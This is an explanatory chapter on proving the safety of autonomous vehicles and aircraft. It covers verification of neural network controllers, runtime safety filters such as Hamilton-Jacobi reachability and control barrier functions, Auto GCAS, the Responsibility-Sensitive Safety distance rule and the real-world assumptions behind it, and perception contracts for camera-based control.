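A system's motion can be harder to verify than its neural network. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a drone a few centimetres wide that glides like the seed of a Javan cucumber. Its network has only 11 neurons before the output. They wanted to prove that the drone eventually gets close to a planned path and stays close forever. Marabou, which verifies only networks, can't handle the equations of flight, and CORA can't handle unlimited time. Even with simplified equations, CORA's enclosures of the drone's possible states grew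 exponentially within a few steps unless the researchers cut the starting set into small pieces.

A certificate can avoid the need to analyze a long chain of rounds. One VNN-COMP benchmark merges a learned safety certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must check over an entire bounded state space that the certificate describes an inductive invariant, so a successful check proves safety for unlimited time. Three tools settled all 12 cases, and half of the certificates were false.

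### How far this is from a driving network

The controllers in the ARCH category have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Modern *end-to-end* driving systems, in which one trained system turns sensor data into a planned path, have far more inputs. Guan and colleagues list images from several cameras, laser scans, radar, maps, route commands and sometimes instructions in ordinary language. Six colour cameras with 1,600 by 900 pixels each together supply about 26 million numbers per frame, compared with about 150,000 inputs for VGG16, the largest network in VNN-COMP. The newest driving systems also build on language models, which commonly have billions of parameters.

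More computing power alone wouldn't close the gap, because a closed-loop proof also requires a description of the images the cameras can deliver in each state, and no equation gives that. One VNN-COMP benchmark replaces the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a second network, which generates the view of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values that vary the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions about the combined network. Their proofs cover the images that the second network can generate, which may not include what a real camera would capture.

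No such proof currently exists for full-size driving networks, and Guan and colleagues list safety assurance during operation among the open problems.

### Safety Nets

Another option is to design the system so that little depends on the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified versions of the ACAS X advice. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte. A network is small enough to fit but makes mistakes.

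A *Safety Net* combines a neural network with a small table of corrections. The researchers train the network on the whole original table and then run it on every entry. Wherever its advice differs from the table's, they store the correct advice in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination matches the original table at every entry no matter how inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network requires a larger second table.

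| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

This method requires no proof about the network's inner workings, because the computer has tried every input the network will ever receive. The system limits those inputs by rounding each real encounter to the nearest entry in the table. The 65 height values span 16,000 feet, an average of 250 feet apart, while a near collision means a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. The original system interpolates instead of rounding, so the two systems can give different advice when an encounter falls between entries.

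An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, did cover the space between the table's entries. Its designers divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes, used network verifiers to check that the advice throughout each box was consistent with the table, and put the boxes that failed into the correction table. But they did this only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

Both designs guarantee only agreement with the original table, which may itself be unsafe. If the table advises a pilot not to climb when climbing is the only safe option, the Safety Net will repeat the mistake. A system for a real aircraft would also be larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full turning system has about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version.

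The approach needs a complete list of inputs and the right answer for each. That rules out cameras, since there are more than 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels.

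## Filtering actions while the system runs

An engineer can also leave a controller unverified and check each of its actions while the system runs. A *safety filter* passes on an action the main controller proposes only if the system can still stay safe afterwards. Otherwise, the filter substitutes another action. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this approach *run time assurance*. The main controller can be a neural network that steers by camera, a human pilot or anything else, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions.

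### Keeping a plan in reserve

One kind of filter always stores a *backup plan*, a course of action that would keep the system safe forever under every allowed disturbance. For a car, the plan might be to brake to a stop and stay there. When the main controller proposes an action, the filter computes every state the system could be in one step later and looks for a backup plan that works from all of them. If it finds one, and nothing unsafe can happen during the step, the system carries out the proposed action and the filter stores the new plan. Otherwise, the system carries out the next step of the old plan.

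We can prove by induction that this keeps the system safe forever. Suppose the filter holds a valid backup plan when a step begins. If it accepts the proposed action, it holds the new plan when the step ends. If it rejects the action, it still holds the rest of the old plan, which is valid because the whole plan was. Either way, nothing unsafe happens during the step, and the next step also begins with a valid plan.

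The argument requires a valid plan at the first step. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff start their car from a standstill, where the plan is to stay put. If someone switches on a filter when a collision is already unavoidable, the induction has no base case.

If the search for a new plan misses one or runs out of time, the system may intervene unnecessarily, but it stays safe. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. The rule that let a car accelerate only when it could still brake in time afterwards is also a filter of this kind.

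### A game against the disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works out in advance which states have a safe future. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from the unsafe set and the disturbance tries to push it in. Let l(x) be the margin in state x, a number that is negative exactly when x is unsafe. For a system that moves in steps, the value V of the game satisfies

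V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) ),

where u is the controller's action, w is the disturbance, and x′ is the state they lead to. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as possible. The controller commits to its action first, so the disturbance can choose the worst reply.

If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can keep the system safe forever, and x belongs to the maximal safe set. If V(x) is negative, then whatever the controller does, some disturbance can drive the system into the unsafe set.

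The toy car problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the controller can either hold the car's speed or brake. On the dry road, each second of braking reduces the speed by between 5 and 8 metres per second, and the gap to the wall then shrinks by the distance the car travels in one second at the new speed. The margin is the gap, so a car that stops just touching the wall counts as safe. A negative gap is how far past the wall's position the car would have travelled if the wall weren't there.

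At 5 metres per second or less, the car can stop at once, so V equals the gap. At 10, the worst grip leaves it moving at 5 and 5 metres closer, so V is the gap minus 5. Working upwards in the same way, V is the gap minus 15 at 15 metres per second and the gap minus 30 at 20. Here are some states at different speeds:

| Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Value after holding speed | Value after braking, worst grip | V |
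|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 20 | −5 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | −30 | −10 | −10 |

A filter can now pass any action that is certain to leave V at zero or above. At 20 metres per second, it lets the car hold its speed if the gap is at least 50 metres, which is almost exactly the rule the toy car has followed from the beginning. The car may therefore hold its speed with a gap of 60 metres, but with a gap of 45 the filter overrides the controller and brakes.

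A computer finds V by setting it equal to l everywhere and then applying the equation repeatedly. Each round looks one step further ahead. For the last state in the table, the value starts at 20 and then becomes 5, −5, −10 and −10, so the state looks safe until the second round. The starting point matters because the equation can have other solutions. For example, V = −1,000 everywhere also satisfies it if no margin is lower than that, but a filter using this V would reject everything. Starting from l leads to the largest solution, which identifies every safe state.

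In continuous time the equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation, which computers usually solve on a grid of states. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) used a grid of 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million, for a robot described by only two coordinates and a heading. With 100 points for each quantity, a drone described by 12 quantities would need 10²⁴ points. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of even the best grid methods at about six quantities.

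### Taking over too late

Many filters check only the sign of V in the current state and take over when V reaches zero. This is sound if they can react instantly, but a computer acts at intervals. If the toy car is 40 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, V is 10, so such a filter lets it hold its speed. At the next check, one second later, the gap is 20 metres, V is −10, and braking can't prevent the collision.

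Borquez measured this effect in simulation. A robot drove at 0.3 metres per second among four round obstacles, while a random disturbance pushed it at up to a tenth of its speed. Its main controller was designed to ignore the obstacles, and the filter could act only every 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. Out of 100 runs at each interval, between 5 and 11 were free of collisions. That number rose to between 67 and 86 when Borquez made the filter take over in every state from which the robot could reach a doomed state within one interval.

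The paper also contains a proof that this earlier takeover prevents every collision, provided the filter can keep the robot out of the doomed states once it is in control. But V was calculated as if the steering could change at every instant, whereas the real filter has to hold each command until the next interval. Borquez attributes the remaining collisions to this mismatch and accepts that the method provides no guarantee. The toy car's filter doesn't have this problem, because it acts at the same time steps that its equation uses.

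### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits until the last moment has to intervene hard. A *control barrier function* h spreads the correction over time. Like a barrier certificate, it marks the border of a safe set, in this case the states where h is zero or more. A certificate applies to a controller that someone has already chosen, but a control barrier function requires only that in every state of the set, some available action satisfies

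h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

where α is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. In each step h can lose at most the fraction α of its value, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposed action.

Oh and colleagues prove that, in a model without disturbances, the value function V can serve as h. V also works as h for the toy car. Let α be one half, and suppose the car can also brake gently, losing exactly c metres per second for any c up to 5. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the wall, V is 20, so it must be at least 10 one second later. After gentle braking, the gap is 30 + c metres and the car needs at most 30 − 3c metres to stop, so V is 4c. If the main controller proposes to hold the speed, the filter therefore slows the car by 2.5 metres per second, which brings V to 10. A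 last-moment filter would let the car hold its speed, and after that only full braking could keep it from hitting the wall.

Engineers have to supply h in advance, along with a model that predicts how each action changes it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main difficulty as finding a function that works within the limits of the brakes, motors or steering. The gap alone, for instance, doesn't work as h. If the car is 20 metres from the wall and approaching at 20 metres per second, the condition requires a gap of at least 10 metres a second later. Full braking on the worst grip leaves only 5 metres, so the filter has no action that satisfies the condition.

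Oh and colleagues tested whether people prefer gradual corrections. In their study, 83 people drove in a racing simulator, 29 with a last-moment filter, 29 with a gradual one and 25 with none. Both filters used the same learned approximation of V. The gradual filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3% against 19.7%), but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Its drivers felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter. They also had significantly fewer failures than drivers without a filter, mainly because they left the track less often. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

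### Filters that simulate the backup

Finding V or h for a complicated machine can be harder than designing one manoeuvre that usually brings it to safety. Backup-plan filters require only such a manoeuvre and a set of states where the machine can then stay safe indefinitely. While the machine runs, they simulate the manoeuvre to check that it would bring the machine safely into that set.

*Model predictive shielding* simulates one step of the main controller followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in the final safe set, the main controller keeps control for that step. Otherwise the backup takes over. A filter called *gatekeeper* also simulates switching to the backup later, and chooses the latest switch that passes the same check. It therefore accepts everything that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

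| Filter | What it needs in advance, besides a model of the motion | What it computes at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi value function | V for every relevant state | The lowest V that could follow the proposed action |
| Control barrier function | h, and a proof that a suitable action always exists | The closest action that satisfies the condition |
| Model predictive shielding | A backup manoeuvre and a final safe set | One step of the main controller, then the backup |
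| gatekeeper | The same, plus a way to predict the main controller's later actions | Longer runs of the main controller, each followed by the backup |

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, the extra search determines whether a robot reaches its goal. The robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre is to hide in a pocket at the side. Past a certain point, the robot can no longer get back to the pocket in time, although it can still reach the goal. Model predictive shielding prevents the robot from passing that point, so it keeps returning to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass once and then continues to the goal, where it is also safe.

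Gatekeeper left the main controller in charge for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for a control barrier function built from the same backup. The robot reached its goal only with gatekeeper. In a simulated motorway drive, gatekeeper never intervened, while the other two made unnecessary lane changes. These are averages of five trials in scenarios that suit gatekeeper's longer search, so they illustrate the problem of excessive caution but don't measure how common it is. If gatekeeper can't search far enough ahead, it does little better than model predictive shielding.

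### Pulling up before the ground

US Air Force F-16s, whose main controller is the pilot, have carried a filter with a backup manoeuvre since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

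Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of these accidents and has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* (2026) also counts three F-22s among the aircraft saved.

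These rescues are good evidence that a filter can work in real emergencies with an unverified main controller. They don't establish a guarantee, because a count of rescues leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin also helped develop the system they describe.

Fighter pilots may fly close to the ground on purpose, so Auto GCAS would be a nuisance if it intervened unnecessarily. Air Combat Command requires that it "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". The US Navy is also to start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel plans to install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

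### Everything other drivers may lawfully do

A car's backup plan also has to account for other road users. Pek and Althoff compute everything that others could *lawfully* do, because a filter that allowed for everything they could physically do would reject nearly every plan in dense traffic. They call the method *online verification* because the car's computer repeats the proof for each new situation on the road.

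The car's ordinary planner proposes a route based on what other drivers will most likely do. The filter computes every place they could lawfully occupy at each moment over the next few seconds. It then finds the last point on the proposed route from which the car can still reach safety and adds a *fail-safe manoeuvre* there, either braking or swerving into another lane. The manoeuvre must avoid all of those places and end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. If the filter can't verify a new route, the car continues with the old one, including its fail-safe manoeuvre.

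One way to end safely is to keep enough distance from the car in front to stop behind it even if it brakes as hard as it can. If the car behind travels at v, reacts after δ seconds and brakes at a, and the car in front travels at u and can brake at b, where b is at least a, the required distance is

v² / (2a) − u² / (2b) + v · δ.

With both cars at 20 metres per second, a = 5, b = 8 and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this comes to 40 − 25 + 6 = 21 metres.

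Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 driving experiments with a BMW, using foam dummies and simulated road users, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one experiment, they replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that set random speeds and steered from side to side. This planner drove the car towards a dummy vehicle for seven seconds before the filter took over and stopped the car just in front of the dummy.

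They also studied how often the filter would intervene in real traffic. In March 2019 a human driver made four trips along a 17-kilometre route near Munich, and the researchers later ran the filter on the recordings. They report results for the trip with the most interventions. The filter produced a fail-safe manoeuvre in 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%) and would have intervened in the other 101. After examining each of those cases, the researchers judged that intervening would have been justified in about half.

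The reported percentages correspond to 47 justified and 54 unjustified interventions. Of the justified ones, 26 arose because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front, 18 because the car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain, and 3 because a pedestrian suddenly entered the road. Of the unjustified ones, 33 arose because the program didn't include right-of-way rules, 14 because the optimisation software failed to find a manoeuvre, and 7 because a vehicle had driven off the map into a parking area. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

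This suggests that online verification need not make a car impractically slow. But we can't tell from the recordings how many collisions the filter would prevent, because it never controlled the car in traffic.

Excessive caution is harder to avoid when the car can't see every road user. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, mention three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV had hidden another road user from a Waymo car. A filter can allow for a cyclist behind every truck, but it may have to brake repeatedly if the ordinary planner ignores that possibility. Nyberg and colleagues therefore use a planner that accounts for hidden road users. It looks for a good route in case nobody appears and keeps a safe response ready in case somebody does. It also rules out hidden positions that no road user could have reached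 unseen. In simulation, the car could drive more efficiently and still keep its safety guarantee, which covers hidden road users who obey the rules.

### Learned value functions

A neural network can approximate V for systems far too large for a grid. The racing filter that Oh and colleagues built takes in 133 numbers about the car, the track and the nearest opponent. They trained it for more than three weeks in the simulator, without giving it any equations for the car's motion.

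*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the idea to failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as a robot arm spilling sweets from an open bag. One network learns to predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. Another learns to recognise failures in images and supplies the margin l. The researchers then train V on futures that the first network generates, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills during this training. In their tests, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with the same controller without it, which left more than a third of the failures.

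An error in the network breaks the induction if it gives a doomed state a safe value. Suppose the toy car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the main controller proposes to hold the speed. A second later the gap will be 25 metres and V will be −5. If the network outputs +1 for that state, the filter accepts the proposal and the car hits the wall. This can happen even if the network is accurate almost everywhere else.

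If someone can prove that the network is never wrong by more than 6 metres, the filter can accept only states for which the network's output is at least 6. Every state that passes has a true V of at least zero. The filter becomes more conservative, since it may reject a state whose true V is almost 12.

The filter also needs a reliable substitute for a rejected action. If it uses the same network to choose one, the choice may be up to 12 metres worse than the best available action, and such losses can add up over several steps. Full braking avoids this problem for the toy car because it never lowers V. With a proven limit on the error and full braking as the substitute, the induction works again.

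Oh and colleagues say any theoretical guarantee for their filter depends on whether the learned function is valid, which they did not set out to prove. For the robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues note that even if V were solved perfectly, the assurance would hold only relative to the data used to train the other two networks.

Derajić preserves part of the guarantee through the design of the network. V can never be greater than the present margin l, so it equals l − r, where the correction r is never negative. For the toy car, r is the stopping distance, which is 30 metres at 20 metres per second. In this *residual* design, the computer calculates l directly from the obstacles it has detected, and the network supplies only r, in a form that can't be negative. A state inside a detected obstacle always gets a negative value, however wrong the network is, because l is negative there and subtracting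 r can't increase it.

The design doesn't ensure that the robot can stay out of the obstacle. If the toy car is 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and the network outputs 15 for r instead of 30, the predicted value is 5 but the true value is −10. In simulations and in experiments with ground and flying robots, Derajić found that the learned functions avoided collisions better than simpler geometric methods. He also trained such functions for systems with up to 13 quantities, too many for a grid. These results improve performance, but a guarantee for the moving robot would still require a proof about r.

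### No safe action left

A system can be in a state with no safe future if it started in one, or if the disturbance was stronger than the model allows. The filter can still choose the action with the highest V. For the toy car 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, that means full braking. With the worst grip, the car then hits the wall at 10 metres per second instead of 20.

However, the action with the highest V isn't always the least harmful, because V measures the margin rather than the severity of the harm. Suppose a car can either swerve two metres into a hedge or brake and strike a pedestrian with the last five centimetres of its travel. If the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, V is −2 for the hedge and −0.05 for the pedestrian, so the filter chooses to brake. To make it choose the hedge, an engineer has to include the severity of each collision in the margin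 or give the filter a separate rule for emergencies.

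## What the proof assumes about the world

"Every future" in a safety guarantee means every future that the model allows. The toy car's filter keeps the car off the wall as long as braking slows it by at least 5 metres per second each second. If spilt oil cuts that to 2, the filter can brake too late, even though the proof is correct.

To apply a proof to a real machine, an engineer needs two further claims:

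World ⊆ Model,  Harm ⊆ Bad.

World stands for every behaviour the real machine can produce, and Model for every behaviour the model allows. Harm stands for the behaviours in which somebody gets hurt, and Bad for those the specification forbids. The proof shows that no behaviour is in both Model and Bad. It rules out harm in the real world if two claims are also true, that everything in World is in Model and that everything in Harm is in Bad. Any behaviour in both World and Harm would then be in both Model and Bad, which the proof has shown to be impossible. No theorem prover can check the two claims, since World and Harm are not mathematical objects. Engineers have to support them by measuring brakes, testing cameras and finding out what people want to avoid.

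### A rule for following another car

Road traffic is a good test of how much depends on such claims. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model they developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Like Fraichard, they accepted that no car can rule out every collision, so they aimed to guarantee that a car never causes one. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and RSS turns one interpretation of that duty into formulas. Its rules cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others would cause.

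The first rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front. It resembles the distance that Pek and Althoff's filter keeps, but it also allows for a rear car that accelerates at up to A before it reacts. As before, the rear car travels at v, reacts after δ seconds and then brakes at a or harder, while the front car travels at u and brakes at b at most. The distance must be at least

v · δ + Aδ² / 2 + (v + Aδ)² / (2a) − u² / (2b),

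or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of half a second, A = 2, a = 5 and b = 8, the rule requires 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

The proof works like the one for filters with a backup plan. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the formula requires. For the first δ seconds of a dangerous situation, the rear car may accelerate at up to A. It must then brake at a or harder until the gap is sufficient again or it has stopped, and once stopped it must not set off while the situation remains dangerous. The formula ensures that no collision happens during this response. No collision can happen outside a dangerous situation, because the gap must become too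 small before it reaches zero. By induction, the rear car never hits the front car. If every car follows these rules, no car hits another from behind.

When several cars are nearby, the program calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. Checking obstacles one at a time failed for the car facing two stalled lorries, because the escape from one led into the other. But in a single lane, every proper response is to slow down, so the responses cannot conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that they could conflict if the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, since the car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

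*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof, in KeYmaera X, that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes limits on how hard both cars brake, and neither driver can enforce them. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the example of a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the front car instantly, so the car slows faster than the proof assumes it can. If this happened in the example above, the rear car would need 54.35 metres to stop but have only 29.35, so it would hit the front car at about 16 metres per second even if it responded exactly as the rule requires.

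An engineer could allow for boulders by setting b to infinity, but the car would then treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to choose the limits, because the limits determine what one driver may assume about another.

The car's dynamics can also differ from the model. Koopman and colleagues describe a driver who starts down a steep hill on dry tarmac and meets ice halfway. Even on level ground, ice can greatly increase the stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 40 metres. If it reaches ice after 20 metres and its braking falls to 0.5 metres per second squared, it slides another 200 metres. The road's average grip, which a weather service might report, is little help because the car's safety depends on the grip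 of the strips of road under its tyres.

The published proof of the distance rule relies on an easily overlooked assumption, that the front car's maximum braking b exceeds the rear car's guaranteed braking a. Without that condition, the two cars can collide while both are still moving, even if the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose a car with good brakes (a = 8 m/s²) travels at 30 metres per second behind a lorry with poor ones (b = 2 m/s²) travelling at 15. With a reaction time of half a second and no acceleration during that time, the formula requires a gap of 15 metres. But if the lorry starts braking when the gap is 15 metres, the car hits it one second later at a relative speed of 13 metres per second. A safe gap would be about 29 metres. Koopman and colleagues found this problem by modelling the two cars' motion and extended the formula to cover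 it.

The specification can be incomplete too. The three Waymo cars that drove into a construction closure in November 2026 hit nothing, so a proof that they never collide would not have ruled out the incident. To rule it out, the specification would also have had to list entering an active closure as a bad outcome.

Finally, the program in the car may not match the formula in the proof. If a programmer types u\*u/2\*b for the last term, most programming languages divide by 2 and then multiply by b. In the example at 20 metres per second, the term becomes 1,600 instead of 25, the required distance comes out as zero, and the car may drive right up to the one in front. The method in *Slow Down, Move Over* prevents this kind of mistake by translating the verified model into Python in steps that preserve the proof. Engineers still have to deal with failing chips and brake lines separately. Shalev-Shwartz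 and colleagues restrict RSS to whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error.

### Is a car that follows the rules provably safe?

Some supporters of RSS say it proves that cars can be safe in the physical world. Critics reply that the theorem describes a simplified world, and that a real car following the rules could still crash because it overestimated its grip or misread the road layout. Supporters answer that RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision, and that ordinary engineering analysis can deal with brakes and road surfaces.

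The critics are right that an honest description of the car would not call it "safe" without listing the conditions the proof assumes. Whether the car stops in time depends on the grip of the road ahead, so a guarantee that it won't cause a collision relies on physical assumptions just as much as a guarantee that it won't be in one. The theorem still supports the claim that the car is safe if those conditions hold, and it is useful because it identifies exactly which quantities an engineer has to measure.

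There is also no rigorous proof that a car following the distance rule acts responsibly. Hasuo (2022) presents this claim as a "theorem" in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, but explains that it is not strictly a theorem because the principles of responsibility are informal. He still thinks such arguments have practical value, for instance in deciding who is liable after a crash.

Hasuo also explains why nobody has proved a whole vehicle safe this way. The proof would have to show that at every moment, either the safety condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out that rule's response. A modern driving program is too complex for that, and the rules would have to cover every kind of traffic situation, each with its own proof. He recommends instead a safety filter that enforces the rules in the situations they cover. In other situations, safety depends on the ordinary driving program.

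Even within one rule, choosing limits that hold everywhere makes the car very slow to get anywhere. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required distance for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car reacts in half a second and may accelerate at 0.3 g in the meantime, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. These are some of their results, in metres:

| Front car brakes at up to | Rear car brakes at 0.05 g or more | 0.3 g or more | 0.6 g or more |
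|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Any rate | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

A car that always allowed for ice under its own wheels would stay about 700 metres behind the car ahead, even on a summer afternoon. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "near freezing, approaching a bridge". Engineers prove the rule separately for each region, with suitable limits, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The proofs are strict within each region, so the only uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. That choice takes judgement. For example, a ball rolling into the street should make the car expect a child, even if its sensors don't detect anyone.

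### Bounding what the camera gets wrong

The distance rule also assumes that the car measures the distance correctly. If the true gap is 25 metres and the camera software reports 30, the car in the first example will calculate that it has enough room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. They argue that this could bring fatal errors down to one in a billion hours of driving with only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. But the calculation depends on the systems failing independently, an objection Butler and Finelli raised about redundant flight software. Heavy fog, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

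Mitra and colleagues treat the perception error as one more disturbance. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the idea to driving with an unreliable speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can obey the speed limit by keeping the needle 5 below the limit. Similarly, if a camera never overestimates a gap by more than 10%, a car that needs 40 metres to stop can stop in time if it starts braking when the camera reports 44 metres.

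A *perception contract* assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates and must meet two conditions. *Conformance* means that the perception software's estimate lies in M(x) in every allowed state and environment. *Correctness* means that the system stays safe even if an opponent picks any estimate from M(x) at every step. Together, these conditions imply that the real system is safe.

A larger set makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) warn in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* that error bounds can make the final guarantee drastically conservative. They let the bound vary with the state to reduce this problem. Suppose a camera's distance estimate can be off by 10 metres at a distance of 100 metres, but only by 1 metre at 10 metres. With a single bound of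 10 metres, the proof would require the car to stay at least 10 metres from everything, but a bound that shrinks with distance would let it get close enough to park.

### Landing by camera

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds certain points of the runway in each image, and a second program works out the plane's position and angle from them. The plane starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and 120 metres up, and it has to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. Otherwise it must abort the landing. The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They didn't know in advance which lighting would be safe, so their algorithm searches for it:

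1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, run the perception software, and fit an error bound that contains a chosen share of its estimates.
2. Compute every state the plane could reach if the errors took any values within the bound.
3. If all these states lie inside the boxes, report the lighting conditions as safe.
4. If at some moment all of them lie outside, report a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the starting positions into smaller sets, discard some lighting conditions and start again.

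After 12 rounds, the algorithm had produced a proof covering one set of starting positions and a range of lighting conditions. Surprisingly, the range excludes some sun angles at nearly normal brightness, where the landing fails because glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. In dimmer light, sun from the same angles helps. The plane left its boxes in eight of ten simulated landings under the discarded conditions, confirming that they were dangerous.

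The correctness of the contract is a matter of proof, but its conformance is not. Li and colleagues measured conformance by sampling. If a share p̂ of n random estimates falls within the bound, then with confidence 1 − q the true share is at least

p̂ − √(−ln q / (2n)).

The researchers aimed for a bound that would contain 90% of all estimates. Of 40,000 samples, 92.4% fell inside it, and from this the formula gives a true share of at least 91.5% with 99.9% confidence. Strictly, the formula applies only to samples that weren't used to fit the bound, but the algorithm fits the bound to the same samples it counts. Thirty new landings provided better evidence, with 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates inside the bound.

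However, the safety proof requires every estimate to fall within the bound. In those thirty landings, an average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside it, and the proof does not cover what happens after such an error. The plane stayed in its boxes every time, but in one landing it left the proof's set of reachable states. The proof therefore applies only to an idealised perception system, although the simulations of the real one are encouraging.

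In a second simulated experiment, a drone flew through a series of gates in fog or poor light. Its perception was so sensitive that the researchers settled for a target of 70%. All 20 test flights succeeded in conditions the algorithm accepted, and 19 of 20 failed in conditions it rejected. This shows that the method can separate good conditions from bad ones even when the guarantee is far from complete.

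In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) got closer to full coverage for an aircraft that taxis by camera. They measured the errors its neural network made on simulated runway images, then computed whether the worst errors within a given bound could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. The aircraft stays on the runway for bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. When the bound covers 99.7%, some sequence of errors takes it off, although the researchers found other settings of the steering program that remain safe.

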